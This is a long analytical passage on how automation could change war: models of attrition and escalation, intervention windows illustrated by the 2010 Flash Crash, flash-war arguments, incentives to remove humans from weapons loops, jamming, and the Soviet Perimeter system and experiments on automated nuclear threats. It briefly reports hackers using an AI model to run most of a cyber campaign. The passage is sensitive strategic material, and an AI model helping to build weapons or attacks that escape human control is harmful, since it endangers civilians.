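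States can disagree like this even if both are rational. Each knows things about its own forces that the other does not, and each has a reason to bluff in order to get better terms. Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, argues that fighting continues while it still has something to teach them. In the model, two states fight a series of battles and exchange offers in between, and one of them doesn't know how strong the other is. It learns from the battles, which depend partly on luck but are hard to fake, and from the other side's offers. A weak state can bargain like a strong one for a while, but it keeps losing battles. The war can end once the two agree on how likely each outcome is, which may be long before it is clear who would win. In general, the more uncertain they are at the start, the longer they fight. (Slantchev (2006) later corrected an error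 in the proof of the equilibrium, in the calculation of one side's beliefs.)

Each side can learn about the other's strength from automated battles at least as well as from human ones, and perhaps faster. Suppose A thinks it equally likely that B's drones are poor, so that A wins 70% of engagements, or good, so that A wins 30%. Each win multiplies the odds that B's drones are poor by 7/3, and each loss divides those odds by 7/3. Once A has three more wins than losses, the odds are nearly 13 to 1. Fleets that clash hundreds of times a day could settle the question in an afternoon.

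However, this knowledge may not last. If B installs new software overnight, A's record against the old version may no longer be a good guide to B's strength. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* lists several reasons why the strength of AI systems is hard to judge. Test scores do not translate into chances of victory, there are no earlier wars to go by, and the systems can behave unpredictably in conditions they were not trained for. The paper is about a war between AI and humanity, but these points apply just as well to two governments assessing each other's fleets.

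Resolve, or how much a side will endure to get its way, is even harder to judge when that side fights with machines. Slantchev argues that willingness to endure the losses of fighting distinguishes a strong opponent from a weak one. In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) points out that a state risking only machines has fairly little to lose, so it reveals little about how much it cares. Lin-Greenberg's players seemed to understand this. When they could choose between a crewed bomber and an unmanned one with similar abilities, some chose the crewed bomber because it showed they had "skin in the game", and many teams wanted to send both.

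Learning does not end every war. *The Power to Hurt* (Slantchev, 2003) shows that costly fighting can occur even between states that know everything relevant about each other, and some wars continue because neither side can trust the other to keep a deal. In wars that learning can end, automation probably makes it easier for the two sides to agree on their strength but harder to agree on their resolve.

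### How long a war of attrition lasts

When two sides can't judge each other's resolve, a war can turn into a test of who gives up first. In the 1970s, the biologist John Maynard Smith described this kind of contest, now called the war of attrition, to explain how animals settle disputes without serious fighting.

Two sides want the same prize, worth V to each. Each pays c per month for as long as the contest lasts. When one gives up, the other takes the prize, and neither can win in any other way. If a side's quitting date were predictable, its opponent would simply wait a little longer, so each side has to be unpredictable. Let each one quit at a rate of λ per month. For its opponent, holding on for a short time dt costs c·dt and brings a chance λ·dt of winning V. The two must balance, or the opponent would do better to quit at once or never to quit. Therefore

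λV = c, which gives λ = c/V.

Either side can end the contest, so it ends at a rate of 2c/V and lasts V/(2c) months on average. For a prize worth 100:

| Cost per month (c) | Average length | Chance of lasting over a year | Average spending per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 months | 9% | 50 |
| 4 | 12.5 months | 38% | 50 |
| 1 | 50 months | 79% | 50 |
| 0.1 | 500 months | 98% | 50 |

Each side's average spending is the monthly cost times the average length, c × V/(2c) = V/2, so together the two sides spend the full value of the prize on average. Lowering the monthly cost doesn't reduce this total, because both sides respond by fighting for longer.

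The cost c includes only what matters to the people who decide whether to quit. Suppose the fighting also harms civilians at a steady rate, and neither government gives that harm much weight. Cutting c from 10 to 1 would then leave each government's total costs unchanged but multiply the harm to civilians by ten.

Automation is also unlikely to remove one kind of loss without adding to another. If 8 of the 10 units of loss are casualties and 2 are equipment, replacing soldiers with machines might eliminate the casualties but double the equipment losses. The total would fall to 4, and the average war would last two and a half times as long instead of ten times as long.

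The most important assumption that automated parties would break is that either side can quit at any moment. A fleet with fixed orders and no rule for stopping never quits. If only one side has such a fleet and the other knows it, the other should give up immediately, which could tempt governments to remove their own ability to quit. If both sides have one, the contest lasts until something outside the model stops it. Governments that can change the orders but seldom review them fall between a side that can quit at any moment and one that never quits.

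The formula also requires the two sides to have the same costs. Suppose an automated side has costs of 1 a month and its opponent has costs of 10. Each side's quitting rate has to keep the other indifferent between fighting on and quitting, so the automated side quits at a rate of 10/100 a month and its opponent at 1/100. The contest then lasts about nine months on average, and the automated side gives up first ten times out of eleven, which is hard to believe. The game also has a more plausible equilibrium in which the side with the higher costs gives up at once, so automating only one side might make a war very short. The long wars in the table apply to conflicts in which both sides are automated.

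Finally, the model assumes that past losses do not affect the decision to continue. People often find it hard to ignore those losses, and a leader may keep fighting so that earlier deaths won't seem to have been in vain. Losing machines creates much less of this pressure, so in this respect automation could make it easier to stop.

### Money, materiel and fleets that rebuild themselves

The war of attrition model leaves out the budgets that limit real wars, and those limits are the strongest reason to doubt that machines could fight indefinitely. Machines need energy, chips, factories and funds, all of which can run short and all of which an enemy can attack. But lower costs make a budget last longer. A government with 200 units to spend can fight for 20 months at 10 units a month, or for 200 months at 1 unit a month.

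So far, replacing soldiers with equipment has not made armed forces cheaper. Ferguson reports that the basic US defence budget was about $480 billion in 2008, when 1.5 million people were on active duty. The request for 2024 was $895 billion, for about 1.28 million. That is an increase from roughly $320,000 to $700,000 per person, not adjusted for inflation. Many things besides automation contributed to the increase, but these figures give little reason to expect that a force with fewer people will be cheap to run.

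Financial strain can restrain a government when casualties do not. CSIS found that Russian support for the war appears to depend more on economic conditions than on military developments. In a survey reported by The Moscow Times (2025), the share of Russians who said their finances had worsened rose from 27% in September 2024 to 36% in February 2025, while the share who wanted defence to be the government's main expense fell from 43% to 36%. Automation leaves this restraint largely in place and may strengthen it, since the losses in a war of machines are mostly financial.

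Equipment losses are a weaker restraint if factories can keep up. Ferguson cites a 2023 estimate that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. Ukraine planned to build a million in 2024, more than eight times that rate. People built those drones, often with parts from abroad. The Russian drone that struck the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia carried a commercial Nvidia minicomputer, which no workshop near the front could have made.

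Self-replenishing production would change the calculation. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, a conflict between robotics companies and governments, robots do enough mining and manufacturing by 2029 to produce more robots, which mine and manufacture in turn. Suppose two equal fleets both work like this. Each grows by a fraction g per month through its own production, and each destroys a fraction k of the other. The size N of either fleet then changes at the rate

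dN/dt = (g − k)N.

If each side destroys 10% of the other's fleet per month and replaces 8% of its own, both fleets halve in about three years and the war winds down. If each replaces 12%, both fleets double in about three years despite constant fighting. As with the response gain, a small change that crosses a threshold decides whether the conflict fades or grows.

Even then, the fleets would eventually stop growing, because robots can't build more robots than the available energy, ore and chips allow. But the fleets could still be large enough to sustain the war, and the usual shortage of equipment would no longer push anyone to negotiate. Each government would give up whatever else the factories could have made. Its citizens might experience that loss as poverty, or hardly notice it if they had never benefited from those factories.

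No country has self-replenishing production, and an automated supply chain would still have weak points. Gartzke expects the winner of a battle between robots to attack the loser's industry, because an enemy that keeps its factories can rearm. Chip plants, power stations and mines are large and hard to hide, and destroying them would slow the fleet's replenishment however well it fought. Self-replenishing production would make a war of machines much harder to end through exhaustion, but it would also give each side a strong reason to attack the economy that supplies the other's machines.

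### Why the violence may move to people

Gartzke doubts that a war between machines would stay between machines. If one robot army destroys the other, the losing government has lost only machines that it built to risk in place of soldiers. It can accept defeat or, if it cares about the issue, refuse and rebuild. The winner then has to offer generous terms or threaten something the loser values more, usually people. The loser also has a reason to attack something else if it cannot beat its opponent's machines.

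The incentive to attack civilians is even stronger if only one side has automated. Its opponent has no enemy soldiers to attack, and may suspect that a state unwilling to risk soldiers would not tolerate many casualties. Gartzke's example is Somalia, where the warlord Mohamed Farah Aidid persuaded President Clinton to withdraw from Mogadishu by killing 18 American soldiers. By the same reasoning, an opponent that cannot reach soldiers has reason to attack civilians in the automated state or in allied countries.

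Ferguson reaches a similar conclusion from history. He argues that human passions will make machine wars "easier to start, harder to finish", and that killing people will remain the aim because human suffering has the greatest effect on political will. He adds that the engineers and factory workers who produce the machines become more attractive targets. In July 2024, American and German intelligence agencies foiled a Russian plot to kill Armin Papperger, the head of a German arms manufacturer that supplies Ukraine.

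Both arguments rest more on reasoning than on evidence. Gartzke acknowledges that no war has ever been fought without human combatants. Ferguson notes that Islamist violence against African civilians more than doubled between 2018 and 2021, and suggests that groups attack civilians when they cannot defeat the remote weapons used against them. But the violence had many other causes, and the increase does not show that drones contributed to it. Attacks on civilians also do not require automation, since states bombed cities on a huge scale in the Second World War, when their armies were full of people. And Gartzke himself expects the weaker side to settle some disputes without fighting, because the gap in strength will be obvious.

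Suffering also doesn't reliably make a government give in. Mueller recounts that in Vietnam, American leaders hoped enough punishment would break the enemy. The punishment was enormous, but the enemy never broke. The United States had lost far fewer people, but it left because it cared less about the outcome.

If Gartzke and Ferguson are right, a long, bloodless war of machines is unlikely. Civilians would die even if machines replaced soldiers on the battlefield, and the resulting exhaustion might eventually push governments to make peace. But suffering can end a war only if it affects someone who can still order the machines to stop. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, people die in great numbers and the war continues because their leaders can no longer easily call it off.

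## How speed closes the time for human intervention

A leader who is willing to stop the machines still needs the order to take effect in time. The intervention window is the time between the first detectable sign of runaway escalation and the point where stopping it no longer helps. Five steps have to fit inside it. People must detect that something is wrong, attribute it to an attack, an accident or a fault, decide what to do, transmit the order, and wait for it to take effect. The time they need is the sum

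T = detect + attribute + decide + transmit + take effect

and an intervention can work only if T is shorter than the window.

### A worked example

Suppose the five steps take 1, 6, 10, 1 and 2 minutes, or 20 minutes in total. Each reply is 1.1 times as large as the one before, and stopping no longer helps once the replies are 1,000 times the size of the first act. Growth on that scale takes about 72 replies at any pace, so the window depends on how quickly the replies follow each other:

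| Time between replies | Doubling time | Window | Size of replies after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7.3 hours | 3 days | 1 (no reply yet) |
| 1 minute | 7.3 minutes | 72 minutes | 7 |
| 10 seconds | 73 seconds | 12 minutes | 93,000 |
| 1 second | 7 seconds | 72 seconds | more than any arsenal could supply |

The same officers with the same equipment have days to spare in the first row and too little time to intervene in the last two. With these numbers, they can no longer intervene once replies come less than about 17 seconds apart.

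Working faster helps the officers only near that boundary. If replies come every ten seconds, cutting the 20 minutes to 10 would bring the officers inside the window, but by then the replies would be about 300 times the size of the first act. If replies come every second, the same cut would make no difference. Earlier detection has a similar limit. Sensors that caught the exchange at a tenth of its starting size would add about 24 replies to the window, which is 24 minutes at one reply a minute but only 24 seconds at one reply a second.

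When the five steps do not fit in the time available, people have a veto they cannot use. This is easy to miss when the veto applies to single shots, because an officer can supervise every launch and still have no control over the course of the war. The officer might have fifteen seconds to stop each launch, which could be enough to see that the target is a radar station and not a school, but is too short to notice that launches on both sides are increasing.

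Automation also shortens some steps more than others. *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance* (Ariga, 2026) describes how a warning of a missile launch over the Korean Peninsula would pass from sensors on the ground and in space through automated processing and data links before it reached a person. Each layer speeds up the warning but also gives an attacker another place to interfere. Detection therefore gets faster, but attribution may get slower because officials have to ask whether someone has tampered with the warning.

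### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The most closely studied case of automated systems acting faster than the people in charge could respond is a stock market crash. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. It regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen minutes, and no news explained either movement. The staffs of the two US regulators responsible, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for shares and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for futures, released joint findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

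The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. Prices had been slipping all day. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the joint findings, the program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

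Buyers were already scarce, though traders could not easily see it. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, an SEC official's account of the investigation, Berman (2010) reports that orders to buy the E-mini fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon. They were down to 15,000 by 2:40 and about 1,000 some four minutes later. But the gap between the best buying and selling prices, which traders often use to judge the health of a market, stayed narrow even as prices dropped.

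High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the early contracts and soon resold them, mostly to each other. In the fourteen seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The joint findings compare this to a game of hot potato. The selling program responded to the extra volume by selling faster, although the market had not yet absorbed the program's earlier sales.

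The 9% rule lets us estimate when this feedback loop would sustain itself. If each contract the program sold changed hands twelve times within a minute, the resulting volume would lead the program to sell 0.09 × 12 = 1.08 more contracts in the next minute. The response gain would then be just above 1, even if no one else wanted to sell.

In the last part of the fall, the E-mini dropped 12.75 points in about half a second on the sale of 1,100 contracts, according to US Senate testimony by Duffy (2010), the executive chairman of CME Group, which owns the exchange. At 2:45:28 a rule in the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices began to rise almost as soon as trading resumed, and by 2:55 they were back where they had been before the crash.

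Many individual shares had not yet reached their lowest price. Trading firms told the SEC's investigators that they had pulled back because prices were moving too fast and they had reached their own risk limits. They could not tell whether the prices were real or the result of a data fault. Accenture, a consulting company, fell from about $40 a share at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and was back at $39.51 a minute later. Berman thought it significant that Procter & Gamble kept falling after it had lost 23%, when about $25 million of purchases might have stopped it there.

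Between the moment when the E-mini broke away from its earlier path and the pause, people had about three and a half minutes. The regulators needed three months to complete their analysis of the share data, and almost five to publish an explanation. The pause required neither attribution nor a human decision, because it responded only to the price. (Regulators later introduced automatic pauses for individual shares as well.)

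### Disputes about the cause

CME Group credited its own pause with the recovery. It pointed out that futures and shares had fallen almost in step until the pause, after which futures stopped falling while shares kept going down. This is good evidence that the pause stopped the fall in futures, though it comes from the company that designed the rule.

In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) found another possible explanation for the recovery. Public reports of trades in a large share fund had been arriving later and later since the crash began, so some traders may have been looking at old prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, shortly after the pause, the reporting system began to label these trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Aldrich and his co-authors call this finding preliminary and do not rule out that the pause had to come first.

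In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that he never meant to complete. According to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, the CFTC alleged that these orders "directly contributed" to the crash. Aldrich and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that the orders caused the crash, because they were far from the current price, and orders at that distance had little or no effect on later prices in their data. They find the evidence consistent with the regulators' original account, in which the crash resulted from an unsettled market and one very large, badly executed order. Sarao later pleaded guilty to this kind of deception, known as spoofing, but his plea does not establish what caused the crash.

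Researchers also disagree about how the fall spread. *The flash crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) used records of individual trades and found that high-frequency firms did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. An earlier version of the study concluded that these firms did not trigger the crash, but that their response to the selling made prices more volatile. Another paper called *The Flash Crash*, by Menkveld and Yueshen, put more weight on a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices equal between markets. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the shares that first showed this breakdown were also the first to crash.

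These accounts are partly compatible, because a large order could have started a fall that fast trading and broken links between markets then made worse. Researchers have had years to study the crash, with records accurate to the millisecond, and still disagree about what started it and what ended it. For the study of war, the length of this dispute may matter more than its outcome, because a commander in a crisis would have only minutes and no access to the opponent's records.

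### From flash crash to flash war

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) draws on the Flash Crash to argue that autonomous weapons could start a war nobody chose. The paper reasons that a weapon that waits for a human command loses to one that does not, so armies have a reason to let software control the response. In a severe crisis, two sides might then place swarms of drones close together. Each swarm would have to react to signs of attack within a split second or risk destruction, but a sign could be false. Sunlight might look like a rocket flame, or a drone might malfunction and turn the wrong way.

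Opponents cannot test their swarms against each other beforehand, so neither side knows how the two sets of software will interact. Altmann and Sauer conclude that the outcome would be unpredictable and could turn a crisis into a war or make an existing war more violent. They limit this conclusion to conflicts in which both sides have such weapons. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped popularise the term "flash war", makes the same comparison with the Flash Crash.

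Altmann and Sauer also draw on the Cold War, when both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack. The causes included sunlight on clouds and a training tape loaded by accident. Each time, people checked the warning and held back. They had time because bombers took hours to arrive and ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes, which was longer than people needed to intervene. Altmann and Sauer fear that faster weapons would remove that extra time.

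They attribute the end of the Flash Crash to circuit breakers set up by the monitoring authorities, but the pause at 2:45:28 came from a private exchange's own software and applied to its futures market. This correction slightly weakens the comparison with war, because even a well-regulated market depended on one company having prepared for such an event.

### The fear of striking second

A side may also attack first because it fears that waiting would be worse. The American economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). His example is a householder who goes downstairs with a gun at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder, knowing this, has more reason to shoot first.

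Each side's fear of attack can feed the other's. Suppose a state loses 100 if it is struck first, 30 if it strikes first, and nothing if there is peace. If it thinks the opponent will strike with probability p, it loses 100p on average by waiting, so striking first looks better once p exceeds 30%. Suppose each side also sees a 5% chance that the other would attack out of plain hostility, and adds 0.8 percentage points for every point of fear it attributes to the other. Their estimates settle where p = 5% + 0.8p, which is 25%. Most of that 25% comes from fear of the other side's fear, but both still wait because it is below 30%.

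If new weapons mean that a side striking first loses 20 instead of 30, the threshold falls to 20%. Both sides now have a reason to attack, though neither has become more hostile. Forces that can survive a surprise attack have the opposite effect. If a side that is struck first loses only 50, and a side that strikes first still loses 30, the threshold rises to 60%.

Altmann and Sauer argue that swarms might lower the threshold for attack because they put none of the attacker's soldiers at risk, could be cheap, and are hard to defend against, since they can arrive from many directions at once. Small drones might also damage the antennas and sensors on which nuclear forces depend. Even if an attacker had little confidence in such a strike, the possibility of one would make a nuclear-armed opponent more nervous. Unlike a flash war, this fear can develop without machines exchanging fire, because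 human leaders can imagine the whole sequence themselves.

### Where the comparison with markets fails

Weapons take time to reach their targets, while an order to sell reaches a market almost at once. The drones in the reported test near Bakhmut flew for about ten minutes before they began to search for targets. With ten minutes between replies, people would have 12 hours to intervene in the exchange in the table above. Even if each reply were twice as large as the last, they would have about 100 minutes, and if each were ten times as large, they would still have half an hour. When weapons take minutes to arrive, the time for intervention therefore depends more on how much larger each reply is than the last than on how fast the software reacts. This objection does not apply to Altmann and Sauer's swarms, but only because they start close together. Scharre's scenario depends on similarly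 short delays.

Traders can also sell the same contract repeatedly, which is how the high-frequency firms produced so much volume from so few contracts. A missile can be fired only once, so a flash war would have to slow down after it had used up the weapons within reach. That limit would offer little protection if some of those weapons were nuclear.

Share prices collapsed in the Flash Crash partly because firms stopped trading and withdrew their buying orders, whereas a military unit that stops firing removes a reason for its opponent to fire. An exchange of attacks is therefore less like the Flash Crash than like the case of the two sellers whose programs reacted directly to each other and drove up the price of a book about flies.

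Other differences make war more dangerous. Market prices recovered within minutes, but deaths are permanent and give each side a reason to continue after the machines have stopped. Opponents in a war also have no shared authority, like an exchange, that can halt both of them at once. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge this, and so does the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, although it otherwise relies heavily on the market comparison. It adds that a person in the loop may only delay escalation unless there is a way to stop every side.

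Recent clashes involving drones moved slowly enough for people to intervene. After Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone in June 2019, President Trump ordered a strike and cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, according to The Forge, an Australian military journal. He had time to reconsider because the strike took time to prepare. The United States carried out cyberattacks on Iranian radar and missile batteries instead.

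The other case escalated further. On 10 February 2018, an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israel. Israel shot it down and bombed the base it came from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel struck Syrian air defences near Damascus. The Forge credits Russian intervention with ending the exchange. People made all of these decisions, and although human control did not keep the replies small, it left enough time for a third country to step in.

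Commanders also have their own reasons to avoid weapons they cannot stop, as the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *When Speed Kills* (2019). Altmann and Sauer partly agree, because an uncontrolled swarm might attack its own side faster than anyone could intervene. This is a serious objection to the idea that armies will hand over control carelessly. It is weaker where commanders believe that a slower system would lose, and weaker still if they think they can stop the weapon but have never compared T with the window.

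### Cyber operations

The market comparison is strongest in cyberspace, because no weapon has to travel physically to its target. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, named cyber and electronic warfare as the areas in which the United States would delegate authority to machines, because events there happen faster than people can react (quoted in Altmann and Sauer). One program can attack a network and another can respond in less than a second, so such an exchange belongs in the bottom row of the table.

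The US defence research agency DARPA held its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas in August 2016. Seven machines searched software for flaws, repaired their own copies and attacked each other's without human help. The contest showed that automated attack and defence can respond to each other for hours. It took place on a closed network under rules enforced by the organisers, so it could not show whether a real exchange of attacks would spread.

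Real attacks have since become much more automated. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers, whom it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used its model Claude against about thirty organisations. The model did 80 to 90% of the work and at its peak often made several requests a second, while people intervened at a handful of decisions. Anthropic investigated for about ten days, banning accounts as it found them. T was clearly too long here, because Anthropic needed days to understand a campaign that ran largely at machine speed. However, this is not an example of two automated systems escalating a conflict by reacting to each other.

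Speed alone does not make such an exchange grow. Automated defences usually block traffic, isolate a computer or repair a flaw, none of which harms the attacker, so their response gain, measured in harm, is zero. A repaired flaw also cannot be used in the next attack. The gain could rise above 1 if governments allowed their software to counterattack. Attribution would then be the most dangerous step to skip, because attackers often work through other people's computers, and an automatic counterattack could hit a hospital or a country that had nothing to do with the dispute.

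A false message can also trigger automated responses in systems that the attackers never entered. In 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. Share prices briefly crashed, according to INSEAD Knowledge. Military systems that use news or social media as intelligence could be vulnerable to the same trick, and people would have to discover that the message was false before the responses had gone too far.

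### RAND's wargame

Most evidence about how people behave when both sides have fast machines comes from wargames. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran one for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020). In the scenario, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against China, the dominant power in its region, and all four had AI and autonomous weapons. The researchers wanted to know whether a conflict would escalate at machine speed if decisions were made that fast.

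In one wargame, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Yuna Wong, who led the work, says the machines escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage. The team had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy only each other while nobody cared. Instead, the fighting grew until people died, and Wong recalls that this changed the game.

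The result shows that such a runaway is plausible to people who work through a crisis in detail, but it is weak evidence of how likely one is. RAND calls the study exploratory and recommends further games with other scenarios. A single game cannot separate the effect of speed from those of the scenario, the players and the rules that decided what the machines did. Lin-Greenberg's controlled games allowed a firmer conclusion about lost drones.

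CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 that used a randomised design. The players had at least ten years of national security experience, and the organisers varied what the players knew about a rival's use of AI. CSIS concluded that the balance of AI capability was unlikely to change how much risk of escalation players perceived. This is consistent with RAND's finding, because people may not see a danger that arises from the interaction of their own system with another. The CSIS result suggests that experienced officials would not become more careful simply because they knew the other side had automated.

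RAND's players also showed resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. A higher setting is a convincing signal because it leaves people less opportunity to change their minds, but this can also eliminate the time humans have to intervene. The researchers expect machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially of de-escalation. A government that raised the setting to frighten its opponent into backing down might therefore miss the opponent's attempt to do so.

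## Why the parties take humans out themselves

Governments can deliberately take people out of the loop even when they understand the danger. A human decision takes time that an opponent may not allow. It often depends on a radio link that the opponent can jam. It also leaves a leader free to back down, which makes threats less believable.

### The race for speed

Suppose two rivals each choose whether to keep a person in the loop or let software act alone. A side that is faster than its opponent gains an advantage s, and the slower side loses the same amount. If one side automates, accidents and false alarms cost each side a on average. If both automate, their systems can also set each other off, and the cost to each side is b. Compared with both keeping their people, the payoffs (A's first) are:

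| | B keeps the human | B removes the human |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the human** | 0, 0 | −s − a, s − a |
| **A removes the human** | s − a, −s − a | −b, −b |

Let s = 10, a = 2 and b = 6. If B keeps its people, A gets 8 by removing its own and 0 by keeping them. If B removes its people, A gets −6 by removing its own and −12 by keeping them. Whatever B does, A does better by automating, and B can reason the same way. Both end up with −6, although both could have had 0 by keeping their people. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

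The result depends on the numbers. Removing the human pays against a human-controlled opponent if s is greater than a. Against an automated opponent it pays if s is greater than b − a, the extra danger from being the second to automate. With s = 10 throughout:

| a | b | Best reply if the opponent keeps its people | Best reply if the opponent removes them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | Remove | Remove | Both automate |
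| 2 | 20 | Remove | Keep | Each tries to automate first |
| 12 | 16 | Keep | Remove | Both hold back if each trusts the other to |
| 12 | 30 | Keep | Keep | Both hold back |

The advantage s is largest where attacks arrive quickly, as in missile defence, cyber operations and fights between swarms at close range. Armies can measure s in their own exercises, but they can't measure most of b that way. A planner who relies only on exercises may therefore think the first row of the table applies when the second or fourth does.

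Rivals who expect to face each other for years have another reason not to automate, because each can respond to the other's automation by automating too. In the first row, a side that secretly removes its people gains 8 a month until the other finds out and automates, then loses 6 a month. If it weights each month at 90% of the month before, cheating leaves it better off only if the change stays hidden for about six months. It might well stay hidden that long, since removing a person can take only a change in software settings, which would not show up in satellite images.

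### Jamming

Jamming can push an army towards autonomy even if it would prefer to keep a pilot in control. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. A drone 10 kilometres from its pilot and 500 metres from an equally powerful jammer receives the jamming 400 times as strongly as the pilot's commands. Hills and directional antennas change the figure, but the pilot's disadvantage grows as the drone approaches a defended target. NPR's reporter saw Ukrainian drones that get around this problem by steering themselves for roughly the last 500 metres.

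A weapon that loses the link to its operator has to stop or carry on alone. If it stops, the enemy can disable it by jamming the link. Suppose a piloted drone hits its target 60% of the time when the link holds and never when it fails. A drone guided by software hits 40% of the time either way. The software does better overall once jamming cuts the link on more than a third of flights. An army can therefore have good reason to choose software that is clearly worse than its pilots are when the link holds.

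Jamming moves the human decision earlier, though it doesn't have to eliminate it. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, so the scene has little time to change after the pilot picks a target. The gap after the human decision was much longer in the reported test near Bakhmut. The Russian drones that struck Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, so the last human decision came no later than launch.

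Both armies in Ukraine also defeat jamming by flying drones that trail a long optical fibre, which carries the pilot's commands without radio. The fibre keeps a person in control until impact, but it limits the drone's range and can snag or break. It suits a single attack drone much better than a large swarm.

Each side's jamming gives the other a reason to build fully autonomous drones without receivers, which cannot be jammed. These drones also cannot receive an order to stop, so nobody can call them back to end a runaway exchange. In the sum of delays that determines whether people can intervene, the "transmit" step never finishes for these drones.

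### A threat that nobody can call off

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Schelling observed that a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can win, because only the other driver can now prevent a crash. Nuclear threats are also hard to make believable. An opponent with nuclear weapons may doubt that any leader would carry one out, because doing so would probably bring devastating retaliation. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) argues that an automated launch system can make the threat more credible, because a computer would launch regardless of the consequences unless someone had programmed it to take them into account.

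As with fleets that cannot quit a war of attrition, the tactic works only if the opponent learns of the commitment in time and has not already made the same one.

The Soviet Union came close to this with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, a system meant to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed the leadership. Schwartz and Horowitz write that, once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a link to the leadership. If it didn't, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. In this account, people decided whether to switch the system on and whether to launch.

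Former Soviet officials contradict each other about the second decision. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) contains interviews conducted for the Pentagon. In one from December 1992, Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said a system then in place would launch all remaining missiles without anyone pushing a button. A combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger command rockets, which would broadcast launch codes to the missiles. Asked whether an earthquake could set it off, he said the system was off and was to be activated only in a crisis.

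Nine months later the missile engineer Viktor Surikov told Hines that he and his staff had designed this automatic trigger, but that Marshal Akhromeev had rejected it on the advice of Korobushin himself. Another general, Andrian Danilevich, said the Soviets had stopped developing such systems because they were too dangerous and unreliable. But *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that several interviewees said the trigger was deployed for use in crises. The records of the Korobushin and Surikov interviews are summaries based on notes, so their exact wording may not be reliable. Most later accounts describe a system in which a person in the bunker makes the final decision.

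Perimeter is also a poor example of deterrence by machine, because Moscow kept it secret, and a threat cannot deter an opponent who has never heard of it. American newspapers described the system in 1993, yet the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation called a 2009 article in Wired a "public unveiling". Valery Yarynich, who helped develop Perimeter, said its purpose was instead to let a leader who received an unclear warning switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the leadership died. Used this way, automation would have given people more time to decide.

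### Experiments on automated nuclear threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automated threats work in three survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. All participants first read an ambiguous warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, then read that Russia would launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign of such an attack. In one version Putin kept control of the decision to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically.

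In the first experiment, in September 2023, about half of 800 members of the public read about the automated threat, and the rest read that Putin would decide. The group that read about the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than the other group did, and the risk of an accidental launch 13 points higher. About 20% of them strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 10.9% of the other group.

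The wording may have exaggerated the difference by stressing that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. A second experiment with about 1,060 people left out that sentence. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

The third experiment, in October 2024, is the most relevant to government decisions. It had 117 Members of Parliament, each of whom read both versions in random order:

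| MPs' average answers | Ambiguous threat | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing it (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental use | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

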